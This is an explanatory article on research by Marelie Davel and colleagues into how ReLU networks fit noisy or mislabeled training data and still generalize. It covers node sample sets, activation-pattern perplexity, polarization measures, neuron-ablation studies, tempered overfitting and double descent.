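# Marelie Davel's research on why deep networks generalize after fitting noise

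## The puzzle of fitting noise, and what a single node learns

A deep neural network is a computer model that learns a task, such as sorting photographs into classes, from examples. It consists of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a value on to the next layer. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's answers on a training set match the labels. Generalization is how well the trained network performs on data not used in training, and it is what matters in practice.

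Why deep networks generalize as well as they do is still unsettled. Many are overparameterized, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training set exactly. Engineers often train them to interpolation, the point at which they fit every training sample, including bad ones, with zero or nearly zero error. According to classical statistics, a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the noise in its training data (wrong labels, ruined images), and should then do badly on new data. Marelie Davel and her colleagues in South Africa have looked for an answer by studying single nodes.

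### Capacity, and the random-label experiment

Statistical learning theory ties generalization to the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. The central theorem, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) present it in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, is that if and only if a class has finite capacity, a large enough training sample makes the training error of every model in the class close to its error on new data, with high probability and for any data distribution. For a given number of samples, the guarantee weakens as capacity grows. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, and for a network with over a million weights and 50,000 training images, the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

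In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave strong evidence against the idea that training only reaches a small, well-behaved part of what an architecture can express. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A small version of the Inception architecture reached 100% training accuracy with both true and random labels, while its test accuracy fell from 85.75% with true labels to 9.78%, about chance, with random ones. A plain network with three hidden layers of 512 nodes, much closer to what Davel's group studies, also reached 100% training accuracy both times, and its test accuracy fell from 52.39% to 10.48%. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Networks even fitted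 images made of Gaussian noise.

The result bears directly on one standard measure of capacity, the Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal{H}$ on samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \operatorname{mean}_{c}\ \max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \frac{c_1h(x_1)+\dots+c_nh(x_n)}{n}$$

Each $c_i$ is randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the formula measures how well the best model in the class can match these values on average. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, this measure is close to 1, its maximum, so a bound based on it rules nothing out. Explicit regularization, which restricts a model during training through methods such as weight decay, did not fully explain generalization either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and random cropping, Inception lost about three percentage points of test accuracy but still generalized.

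A less famous experiment in the same paper matters more for the study of noise. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the labels corrupted. The networks again fitted every label, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the corrupted share approached 100%. A network can therefore memorize many corrupted labels and still keep part of the real signal in the same weights.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is the condition for a guarantee that holds across all distributions, and that a model may generalize without any guarantee. They also explain why a sharper bound of the same type would not help with noisy data. Suppose even the best possible classifier gets a fraction $q$ of new samples wrong. An interpolating model has a training error of 0 and an error of at least $q$ on new samples, so the gap between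 the two is at least $q$, however much data one collects. They regard the puzzle as open in 2026 and are unconvinced by the popular answer that training tends to produce "simple" solutions, since no theorem they know of connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalization.

### Davel and her group

Davel is a research professor of engineering at North-West University, where she directs the MUST (Multilingual Speech Technologies) Deep Learning group and holds a national research chair, according to the university's *Deep neural networks*. Her main co-authors on generalization are Etienne Barnard, who came to the subject from pattern recognition and speech processing; Marthinus Theunissen, whose doctorate Barnard and Davel supervised; and Coenraad Mouton. The group describes generalization as a long-standing theoretical interest, which it pursues alongside applied work on speech,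 space weather and cattle identification.

### Which samples change a node's weights

The group's node-level account begins with an odd regularity that Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) noticed in trained deep neural networks (DNNs) and described in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*. They worked with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every node receives input from every node in the previous layer. Their nodes used ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns all others into zero. A ReLU node is therefore either on or off for any given sample, so one can calculate the percentage of samples in each class that turn it on.

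In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 nodes, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, most nodes in the first two layers were active for some samples from several classes. Deeper in the network, a typical node was active for nearly all samples of a class or for none of them. Since the weights start out random, something in training must produce this pattern.

To see what, take a node $j$. Write $a_k$ for the value that arrives from node $k$ in the layer before, and $w_{jk}$ for the weight on that connection. The node forms the sum $z_j = \sum_k w_{jk}a_k$ and outputs $a_j = z_j$ if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error $E$, and the chain rule splits that effect into three factors:

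$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial a_j}\cdot\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_j}\cdot\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial w_{jk}}$$

The last factor is $a_k$. The middle factor is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when the node is on and 0 when it is off. If the node is off for a sample, the product is zero, and that sample contributes nothing to the change in any weight feeding the node.

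The remaining factor, $\partial E/\partial a_j$, describes what the node's output does further along. That output travels to the final layer by many paths, each running through one node per layer, and a path carries a signal only if every node on it is on. Every active path contributes the product of its weights times the error at the output where it ends. Adding this up over a batch of samples gives the full update:

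$$\Delta w_{jk} = \eta \sum_{s\in S} a_k^{s} \sum_{p\in P_s}\Big(\prod_{w\in p} w\Big)\big(y_p^{s}-\hat{y}_p^{s}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size), $S$ contains the samples for which both $j$ and $k$ are active, $P_s$ is the set of active paths from $j$ for sample $s$, and $y_p^s-\hat{y}_p^s$ is the target minus the network's output at the end of path $p$. Up to a constant, the formula holds for the two usual ways of scoring a classifier, squared error with linear outputs and cross-entropy with softmax outputs. Theunissen (2021) derives the same rule by a shorter route in *Generalization in deep learning*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work. Theunissen calls the samples for which a node is active the node's sample set, and calls the inner sum over paths, with its sign reversed, the node-supported cost.

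For example, consider a node with two inputs and weights (1, −1). Sample (2, 1) gives $z = 2 - 1 = 1$, so the node is on. Sample (1, 2) gives $z = 1 - 2 = -1$, so it is off. The node feeds a single output through a weight of 0.5, the output for the first sample is 0.4 below its target, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first weight then changes by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the second by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the new weights are (1.04, −0.98). Because the node is off for sample (1, 2), that sample does not affect this update, however badly the network misclassifies it, and any correction has to come from weights elsewhere in the network.

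Its sum at this node has still moved, from −1 to −0.92. A sample outside the set does not influence the weights, but changes in the weights affect its sum, and over many steps samples can enter or leave the set.

Theunissen also interprets this geometrically. The sum $z_j$ is the product of the lengths of the weight and input vectors and the cosine of the angle between them, so a node is on exactly when that angle is below 90 degrees. In the example, the angles are about 72 and 108 degrees. All members of a sample set therefore lie on the same side of a plane through the origin. This makes them similar only in a weak sense, because each side is half of the space. For example, (100, 1) belongs to the same set as (2, 1).

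The algebra is ordinary backpropagation written out path by path, and it is exact for a single step of plain gradient descent. However, Davel and colleagues trained most of their networks with Adam, an optimizer that mixes in a running average of earlier gradients, so samples that no longer activate a node can still change its weights. Theunissen acknowledges this and analyzes the gradient before this averaging, reasoning that both methods start from it.

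### Two systems in one set of weights

Davel and colleagues interpret the update rule as two systems working through the same nodes. The discrete system is the set of on-or-off values, one for each pair of a sample and a node. The continuous system includes the strengths, which are the values of $z$, and the gradual adjustment of the weights that produce them. When a sample passes forward through the network, the discrete system determines which nodes' sample sets it belongs to. When the error passes back, the continuous system adjusts each node's weights to fit the samples in that node's set.

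Theunissen uses this to explain how a node comes to favor a class. Suppose a node in a digit classifier has many 7s in its sample set, and a higher output from the node would reduce the error on them. Updates then strengthen the weights from the inputs those 7s share. Other 7s share the same inputs, so their sums rise too, and some cross zero and join the set. If a lower output would reduce the error, the weights shrink and 7s drop out of the set. This movement slows as the node-supported cost approaches zero. In both cases the sample set drifts toward including all of a class or none of it, which is the pattern that prompted the inquiry.

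### From one pattern per sample to one per class

To measure the discrete system, Davel and colleagues looked at whole layers. For each sample they recorded the pattern of a layer, a string of ones and zeros showing which nodes were on, and asked how many different patterns the layer produced for a single class. If $n$ of the $N_c$ samples in class $c$ share a given pattern, the entropy of the patterns in layer $l$, and the perplexity derived from it, are

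$$H(c,l) = -\sum_{n}\frac{n}{N_c}\ln\frac{n}{N_c}, \qquad P(c,l) = e^{H(c,l)}$$

where the sum runs over the distinct patterns. Perplexity works as an effective count. Four samples with four different patterns give a perplexity of 4, two patterns shared by two samples each give 2, and one common pattern gives 1.

They trained MLPs on MNIST and on FMNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format. Some networks had one to ten hidden layers of 100 nodes each, and others had ten layers with widths from 20 to 200 nodes. They trained each design from three random starts, without dropout, batch normalization or artificially enlarged data, and kept the version of each network with the lowest validation error. They then computed perplexity on about 1,000 test samples per class.

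In large enough networks, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers, where almost every image had its own pattern, and very near 1 in the later layers. The drop was steep, especially in wide networks, though more gradual on FMNIST. It happened at about the same depth regardless of network size. Deeper networks did not spread the work of sorting images into classes over all their layers. They finished it early, and the extra layers passed the resulting class code along.

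Very narrow networks had lower perplexity in the early layers and higher test error. Twenty nodes allow over a million patterns, far more than the number of training images, so a shortage of possible patterns cannot be the reason.

A perplexity of 1 means that all samples of a class share a pattern, but two classes could still share the same one. A layer in which every node is always on would score a perfect 1 without distinguishing any classes. A second measure is therefore needed to check whether the patterns differ between classes.

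It also applies only to MLPs. Test error in these networks fell with the first few added layers, then levelled off and did not rise even at 20 layers. Another North-West University doctoral thesis, Molapo's *Generalisation in deep convolutional neural networks* (2025), compares this behavior with that of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image instead of connecting every node to every node in the next layer. On MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks kept improving with depth fairly reliably, whereas an MLP with a single hidden layer can probably do as well as one with many. Molapo's explanation is that stacking convolutional layers biases the network toward smoother maps from input to output, which suits real images because they are smooth in the relevant way.

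Molapo's result for MLPs agrees with Davel and colleagues' finding that later layers only relay a finished code. The result for convolutional networks is evidence against extending that idea to them, because layers that improve generalization are doing more than relaying. Davel and colleagues suggested in 2020 that some of their findings might extend to more complex architectures, but this now looks doubtful for their findings on the role of depth. Molapo's result is not Davel's work, as the university's record lists Barnard as the only advisor and does not mention her.

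### Classifiers built from node statistics

The second set of experiments in the 2020 paper provides the missing check on whether patterns separate the classes. Davel and colleagues treated every node as a small classifier. In slides for a talk of the same title, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues give the example of a node that is on for 85.4% of the training samples of class 1, 43.2% of class 2 and 10.5% of class 3. If a new sample turns this node on, the evidence favors class 1 over class 3 by roughly eight to one, while if the node stays off, it favors class 3 over class 1 by about six to one.

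These percentages make up the discrete estimate. A continuous estimate compares the strength $z$ with a smoothed curve of the values each class produced in training. A combined estimate uses the continuous value when the node is on and the discrete one when it is off. The researchers then multiplied the estimates over all nodes in a layer, weighted the result by how common each class is, and took the most probable class as the layer's prediction. This treats the nodes as independent, although they are not.

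This crude method worked very well. In a network trained on FMNIST with six hidden layers of 100 nodes each, all three classifiers reached virtually the same accuracy in the later layers, matching or slightly exceeding the network's own. The discrete classifier did this using only which nodes were on or off, so those patterns differ between classes in the later layers. In the first layer, the combined classifier was more accurate than the other two. The agreement appeared only in networks with enough layers, and the discrete classifier lost the most accuracy when layers were narrow.

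During the first few hundred weight updates, though, the continuous classifier performed poorly compared with the discrete one, and Theunissen notes that early layers briefly outperformed late ones. This fits the idea that nodes near the input become attuned to classes first and later nodes build on them.

Davel and colleagues repeated the test with sigmoid nodes to check whether the result depended on ReLU's built-in on-off switch. A sigmoid node's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and they counted a node as on when its output was above 0.5. The discrete system emerged again, though the continuous one performed slightly better in deeper layers.

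### Does the network work this way?

The layer classifiers show that a layer contains the information needed to classify a sample, but not that the network uses it in that form. Davel and colleagues computed the class percentages themselves using the training labels, and they state that neither the nodes nor the layers use these probabilities directly. Any layer of an accurate plain feedforward network must contain enough information to produce accurate answers, because each layer's values fully determine everything that comes after. It is surprising that such a simple method can recover those answers. Testing whether the network relies on the patterns would require changing them, for example by switching nodes off or giving one sample another's pattern, and checking whether the predictions change accordingly. The 2020 paper has no such experiment.

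The paper also does not show that cooperation among nodes makes networks generalize. The group states in the introduction that the paper does not directly relate its view to generalization, but suggests in the conclusion that generalization arises from the combined contributions of many separate classifiers, some very general and some very specific. This is best taken as a hypothesis. Five years later, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, still found few studies that link the clusters inside a network directly to generalization. They compared convolutional networks with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales a layer's values during training. On CIFAR10, both kinds fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the normalized networks scored 86.0% on unseen images, against 79.4% for the others,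 and their internal clusters tended to be better formed. These results are encouraging for the group's view, but batch normalization changes many things at once, and the better clusters may be a by-product.

Van der Spoel and Rabe (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between diversity and generalization in deep neural networks*, address the cooperation idea more directly. They treat a single network as an ensemble of predictors and apply the usual measures of how much an ensemble's members differ. In this exploratory study, deeper layers were generally more diverse, particularly in MLPs.

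The largest gap is that Davel and colleagues do not compare how nodes respond to corrupted and clean samples. They mention in passing that noise in the training data, like other sources of randomness in training, generally raised layer perplexity. But the update rule holds just as well for a network trained on random labels, whose nodes also have sample sets. Zhang and colleagues raised the same objection to uniform stability, an older explanation based on how little replacing one training sample changes a training method's result. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a network that generalizes from one that has only memorized. Sample sets can distinguish them only if their contents differ between the two cases, for instance if corrupted samples gather at different nodes from clean ones.

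## How nodes separate noisy samples from clean ones

In *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning*, Theunissen, Davel and Barnard (2020) added the noise themselves so that they would know which samples were corrupted and could check whether these gather at different nodes from clean ones. The paper extends an earlier conference paper, *Insights regarding overfitting on noise in deep learning* (2019), with another dataset, more random starts and finer steps in the amount of noise.

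They used three kinds of noise, and in each case every training sample had the same probability of corruption:

- Label corruption replaces the label with a wrong one, chosen at random from the other classes. The image stays as it was.
- Gaussian input corruption keeps the label but replaces all the pixels with random values. These come from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the original image.
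- Structured input corruption keeps the label, turns the image 90 degrees counterclockwise and inverts its brightness. The result looks unlike any original image, but corrupted images of the same class still resemble one another.

The networks were MLPs with ten hidden layers of 512 nodes each, about 2.8 million weights. Each was trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, FMNIST or KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters in the same format). The researchers used no explicit regularization and trained each network until it fitted every image or had passed through the data 1,500 times. Of 297 networks, 293 reached zero training error, and the other four misclassified at most two images each. The researchers used ordinary stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam, so the rule that only a node's sample set changes its incoming weights applies directly.

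Label corruption raised the error on 10,000 clean test images in proportion to the corruption rate. Both kinds of input corruption had almost no effect on the error until too few clean samples remained to learn the task from. Theunissen and colleagues expect that point to depend on the difficulty of the task, and all three of their datasets are fairly easy.

The result for structured corruption is the less surprising of the two, since a network can learn more than one appearance for a class. In the thesis, Theunissen trained one network on all three datasets with shared labels, so that one class contained the digit 6, shirts and a Japanese character. The network generalized to each test set as if it had been trained on that dataset alone.

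### Similarity or compartments

Theunissen and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, the network memorizes individual samples and classifies a new image correctly if it is close enough to clean training images. In the second, the network's function is divided into regions, some with general rules about the task and others with ad hoc rules for corrupted samples. They acknowledge that the test errors are compatible with both.

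The test errors are weak evidence about the role of nodes, because a much simpler method with no nodes can also fit noisy labels and still classify some new images correctly. The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new image the label of the most similar training image, and it fits its training set perfectly. If the classes are well separated, the nearest training image almost always shows the same kind of object. When a fraction $r$ of the training labels are wrong, that image has a wrong label with probability $r$, so the error on clean test images is about $r$, or 10% at 10% noise and 50% at 50% noise.

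Gaussian input corruption affects this rule very differently. Two handwritten 3s share many bright and dark areas, whereas a 3 and an image of random pixels match only by chance. The nearest neighbor of a clean 3 will therefore usually be another clean 3, as long as enough of them remain. The rule should reproduce both main results without any compartments, so evidence for compartments has to come from what happens inside the network.

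### Measuring the separation

The first of the group's internal measures asks how tightly a node's sample set clusters around its weights. For layer $l$ it is

$$\mu_{\cos}(l) = \operatorname{mean}_{j}\ \operatorname{mean}_{s\in S_j}\ \frac{a_j^{s}}{\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert a^{s}\rVert}$$

where $S_j$ is the sample set of node $j$, $a_j^s$ is the node's output for sample $s$, $w_j$ is its vector of incoming weights, and $a^s$ is the vector of values arriving from the layer before. Each term is the cosine of the angle between the sample and the weights. A sample that only just belongs to the set, at nearly 90 degrees, scores close to 0. One at 72 degrees scores about 0.3, and one that points in the same direction as the weights scores 1.

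The average was generally higher in later layers. Label corruption moved the rise deeper into the network, Gaussian corruption moved it closer to the input, and structured corruption changed little. Clusters therefore form at different depths for different noise, but a tight cluster can still contain both clean and corrupted samples. To measure the mixture, Theunissen and colleagues defined the polarization of node $j$ for class $c$:

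$$\text{polarization}(c,j) = 2\left|\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\tilde{n}_{cj}}{n_{cj}}\right|$$

Here $n_{cj}$ is the number of samples of class $c$ that turn the node on, and $\tilde{n}_{cj}$ is the number of those that are corrupted. The score is 0 for an even mixture and 1 if the samples are all clean or all corrupted. The researchers averaged this score over all classes and nodes in a layer.

Nodes' sample sets tended to strongly favor either clean or corrupted samples, especially with Gaussian corruption. With label corruption, the scores were lower in the early layers, as expected, because a mislabeled 3 still looks like a 3. Davel and her colleagues concluded that the results support the idea that networks process clean and corrupted samples in separate compartments.

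### What chance alone would produce

A node can score highly without separating noisy samples from clean ones. Suppose a fraction $r$ of all samples are corrupted and a node's activity is unrelated to corruption. Then about a fraction $r$ of the node's sample set will also be corrupted, and its score will be about $2|1/2-r|$, which is 0.8 at 10% noise.

Small sample sets raise the score further. If only one sample of a class turns a node on, that sample is either clean or corrupted, and the score is 1 whatever the noise rate. Binomial probabilities give the average score of a node whose activity is unrelated to corruption:

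| Samples of the class that turn the node on | 10% noise | 25% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The 2020 paper does not correct for this, and its layer average gives the same weight to a set of one sample as to a set of several thousand. This matters most in deep layers, where nodes in networks trained on clean data tend to be on for nearly all of a class or nearly none of it. A node that is on for the whole class scores exactly the chance value, while one that is on for only two or three stray samples can easily score 1.

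For large sample sets, the chance level at a given noise rate is the same for all three kinds of noise, so it cannot explain why Gaussian corruption produced higher scores than label corruption in the early layers. High scores at 50% noise are also informative if the sets are large. But the chance level is lowest at 50%, so scores would dip there even if the early layers could not separate the samples at any noise rate. This could explain why those layers separated label noise worst at 50%, which Theunissen takes as a sign of how hard the separation is.

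One could easily compute a fair baseline by shuffling the marks "clean" and "corrupted" among the samples of each class, recalculating the scores and checking how far the real scores exceed them. In a later chapter, Theunissen replaces the plain ratio of corrupted samples in a sample set for a related purpose, calling it "generally uninformative" because the network learns to tell classes apart, not clean samples from corrupted ones. The replacement also accounts for the share of a class's corrupted samples that turn the node on, which gives tiny sets much less weight.

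### The modular fitting hypothesis

Theunissen turned the compartment explanation into the modular fitting hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each node in a ReLU network fits only a subpopulation of training samples that are similar in the previous layer. The network then relies on the regions most similar to a new sample to make a prediction, so nodes that fitted sufficiently different samples don't affect it.

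For a clean test image of a 3, a node that fitted Gaussian noise would be off, and its output of zero would not affect later layers. But a node that fitted a 3 mislabeled as an 8 could turn on, because other 3s probably share the features that activated it for the mislabeled image. Theunissen and colleagues accept this. In their account, the network processes correct and mislabeled samples separately during training, but test images activate both groups of nodes.

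If the hypothesis is right, a larger network need not generalize worse, because the extra nodes give it more room to keep conflicting samples apart. The group compares this to a database, where adding rows or columns does not make the answers to existing queries less accurate.

This is a reasonable account of input corruption, but it depends on what "sufficiently" means. Unless one can say in advance how different two samples must be, the account fits almost any result, because one can decide afterward that harmless noise was different enough and harmful noise was not. ReLU's off switch does not supply a threshold, since a node is on for half of all possible directions. The claim about nodes is easier to test. If separate nodes hold the noise, then switching them off should destroy the network's memory of the corrupted samples without changing its answers on clean ones. The 2020 paper does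 not include that experiment.

### Switching neurons off

Other researchers have done it, though on different networks and only with wrong labels. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for instance, 60 + 50 gives 13. The task is convenient because the exact solution is known: the weights of each neuron form a wave. To measure how close a neuron comes to this, the researchers split its weights into frequencies with strengths $\tilde{u}_i$ and computed the inverse participation ratio:

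$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i |\tilde{u}_i|^4}{\left(\sum_i |\tilde{u}_i|^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is near 1 when a neuron's weights form a single clean wave and near 0 when they are spread evenly over many frequencies. With 35% of the training labels corrupted, networks without regularization memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly every test sum right. Their neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. When the researchers removed neurons starting with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the corrupted samples dropped while test accuracy stayed high. Starting with the highest ratios had the opposite effect.

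This is the clearest demonstration so far that separate neurons can handle rules and exceptions, but it does not support the group's explanation of how that happens. These neurons squared their input instead of using ReLU, so they had no off state, and practically every sample could change every neuron's weights. The separation must therefore have come from something other than sample sets.

The high test accuracy contrasts with the image results, and how much a memorized error spreads seems to depend heavily on the task. In modular addition, a wrong answer for 60 + 50 has no lookalikes among the test questions, since even 60 + 51 has a different answer, whereas a mislabeled image of a 3 has thousands of lookalikes.

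The separation is less clear in image networks. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. For each of 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled images, they switched off the most important neurons (whole channels, in convolutional layers) one by one until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabeled images and 15.7 for clean ones, and the removals for mislabeled images did less damage to accuracy on the rest of the training set. The critical neurons were scattered across much the same layers for both kinds of image.

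A low count does not prove that those five neurons store the sample, because a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network may be enough to push a memorized exception back toward its true class. In another experiment, which supports this explanation, Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time and retrained it on clean samples only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, although the layer had been retrained without them, so the information was present elsewhere in the network.

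They also forced a separation by keeping some neurons always on during training and reserving others for particular samples. Switching off the reserved neurons afterward cut accuracy on mislabeled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. An ordinary dropout network of comparable sparsity still fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly, so a designer can impose this clean division, but the result is not evidence that standard training produces one.

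Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, come closest to testing the group's idea because they used ReLU networks, although theirs had two layers and were trained on modular arithmetic. They ranked neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the output. They then selected the set from the top of the ranking that gave the best accuracy on clean validation data, and the smallest set from the bottom that still reproduced the noisy labels. The two sets did not overlap in wide enough networks, as modular fitting would predict.

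But keeping only the top set improved test accuracy much less than keeping all the neurons and removing everything except the strongest frequency from each one's weights. When Liu and Lu did the latter, test accuracy was nearly perfect even in networks trained with 80% wrong labels. The rule was therefore spread over many neurons, and much of the memorized noise was in the same neurons, at other frequencies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports something similar for ReLU networks. Idealized models built from the wave patterns in the weights reached 95.8% accuracy, while the noisy networks those patterns came from reached 0.40%.

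One of Liu and Lu's checks changed every neuron's sample set. After training, they replaced ReLU with its mirror image, which turns positive values into zero and passes on negative ones with their sign flipped, so each neuron was on for exactly the samples that used to leave it off. Test accuracy held up or improved, while accuracy on the noisy labels fell. In these networks, memorization depended on which samples turned a neuron on, but the general rule did not. This result matches only half of what the modular fitting hypothesis leads one to expect, and the task has an unusual symmetry that images lack. Nobody appears to have run such tests on the ten-layer image networks from the 2020 paper.

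### Benign in which sense?

Theunissen and colleagues call the fitting of noise benign because it leaves the network able to generalize. In statistics the word has a stricter meaning. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, define three outcomes by what happens to the expected test error as the number of training samples grows without limit. For a problem with $K$ equally common classes:

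- Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve.
- It is tempered if the error settles above that minimum but below $1-1/K$, the error of random guessing.
- It is catastrophic if the error approaches $1-1/K$.

By this standard, the label-noise result does not look benign. With ten classes and a corruption rate $r$, a fraction $1-r$ of the samples keep their true label and each wrong label appears on $r/9$, so the true label is the most common one when $r$ is below 90%. Given enough data, an ideal classifier could choose the most common label among similar images and make almost no mistakes on clean digits, even at 80% noise. Benign overfitting would give a nearly flat error curve, but the error of the group's networks rose in proportion to the noise, like that of the nearest-neighbor rule, a standard example of tempered overfitting.

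The resemblance is not proof, because Theunissen and colleagues kept the training set at one size, while the definitions describe the limit as the training set grows. Mallinar and colleagues varied the size and found that, on a two-class version of MNIST, both the nearest-neighbor rule and MLPs trained to interpolation settled at an error clearly above zero. So did a large convolutional network that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles. Its error curves approached straight lines with a slope of one, so each extra percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of test error. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, an interpolating MLP failed to learn it fully from slightly noisy labels.

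A network can fit corrupted inputs made of random pixels without lowering its test score, because clean test images never come from the part of the input space that random pixels occupy. That result can fairly be called "benign", but input corruption is a much easier kind of noise for a network to tolerate.

There are proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks, but they rely on conditions that these experiments do not meet. Mallinar and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Frei and colleagues that two-layer networks can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error on certain data distributions. The proof requires the number of samples to be at most roughly proportional to the number of input dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and the group trained on 55,000 of them, about 70 samples per dimension. Liu and Lu discuss another proof, for two-layer ReLU networks on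 a noisy version of the XOR problem, but it keeps the second layer's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training updates them.

The number of dimensions matters because noise has more room to stay local in a high-dimensional space. Mallinar and colleagues work this out for kernel regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training samples and that also describes certain infinitely wide networks. The kernel has a series of eigenvalues, which govern how readily it learns patterns of increasing complexity. If the $i$-th eigenvalue shrinks like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, and the noise in the training targets has variance $\sigma^2$, then the squared test error of an interpolating model approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$. The best possible value is $\sigma^2$. For the kernel of a wide ReLU network on $d$-dimensional data, $\alpha = (d+1)/d$, which leaves an excess of

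$$\frac{d+1}{d}\,\sigma^2 - \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{d}$$

The excess is a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions and a hundredth of it in a hundred dimensions. The overfitting is tempered in any fixed dimension but gets closer to benign as the dimension rises. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics and applies to regression. Classifiers seem more sensitive to noise, as the slope of one suggests.

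Training length also matters. Mallinar and colleagues trained MLPs of identical design on the two-class MNIST task, either for a single pass through the data or until they fit every sample (interpolation). With more data, the error of the networks trained for one pass approached zero despite the wrong labels, while the error of the interpolating networks stayed above zero.

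## The order in which samples are fitted, and double descent

The advantage of a single pass suggests that networks learn the general rule before they memorize the exceptions. Theunissen, Davel and Barnard had studied that order since 2020 and used it to explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again.

In model-wise double descent, test error first falls as network size increases, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and falls again for larger networks. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a network can only just fit every training sample. In epoch-wise double descent, test error follows the same pattern within a single network as it trains for more epochs, or passes through the training data.

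Belkin and colleagues named the model-wise form in 2019, after finding it in small neural networks, decision trees and other models. Nakkiran and colleagues then demonstrated both forms in larger networks and found them strongest when the training labels contained noise. Other researchers had seen similar behavior as early as 1989 (Gu, Zheng and Aste, 2023, *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*), but their findings attracted little attention.

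### What a network has learned at its best

The 2020 paper on benign interpolation includes a small example of epoch-wise double descent. When networks were trained on mislabeled images, error on the validation data (held-out images used to monitor training) fell, rose, and then dropped slightly as the network came close to fitting every training sample. The last drop was easiest to see when clean samples outnumbered mislabeled ones, and it did not appear with either kind of input corruption.

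Theunissen and colleagues then trained networks for 50 epochs and kept the version of each with the lowest validation error, a practice called early stopping. At that point, the networks had fitted nearly all their clean samples and few of the mislabeled ones. Even when every label was wrong, they had fitted only a small fraction of the samples.

Based on this, the group conjectured that networks first fit easy samples, which share input features that gradient descent can use, and then fit the rest if they have enough capacity. They suggested that near interpolation, the network has a representation that suits most of the training set, and further training can improve generalization slightly. Theunissen and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the idea that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize noise, and present their use of it to explain epoch-wise double descent as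 their own contribution.

The conjecture explains the first fall and the rise well. It explains the second fall less well, because it does not show why more training on a set full of wrong labels should help with clean images. Theunissen's thesis tries to explain this.

### Why similar samples come first

Theunissen starts from Satrajit Chatterjee's coherent gradients hypothesis. Each update to a weight adds up the pushes from all the samples in the node's sample set. Typical 3s share strokes, so they tend to push a weight in the same direction. If 1,000 of them each push by 0.001, the total is 1. If their directions are random instead, the pushes mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.03. The network therefore improves much faster on samples that resemble one another. Once it classifies them well, their error is small, their pushes shrink, and the uncoordinated pushes from other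 samples begin to matter.

If this is right, different networks should fit the same samples first. Theunissen tested the idea on all 60,000 MNIST training images with 75 MLPs, using five random starts for each combination of one to three hidden layers and five widths from 32 to 512 nodes. All 75 reached zero training error. For each image, Theunissen recorded the update after which the network never misclassified it again, and calculated how closely its loss (the quantity that training reduces) moved together with the loss on test images:

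$$g(s)=\operatorname{mean}_{d}\ R\big(\Delta\ell(s),\,\Delta\ell(d)\big)$$

Here $\Delta\ell(s)$ lists the changes in the loss on training image $s$ from one checkpoint to the next, $d$ runs over the test images, and $R$ is the correlation between the lists for $s$ and $d$. $R$ is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together and −1 if they move in opposite directions.

The networks fitted the images in much the same order. They began with neat 0s and 1s, which are numerous and have little in common with other digits, and ended with images that were skewed or contained odd marks. Images fitted early had higher scores, although the scores of those fitted late varied widely.

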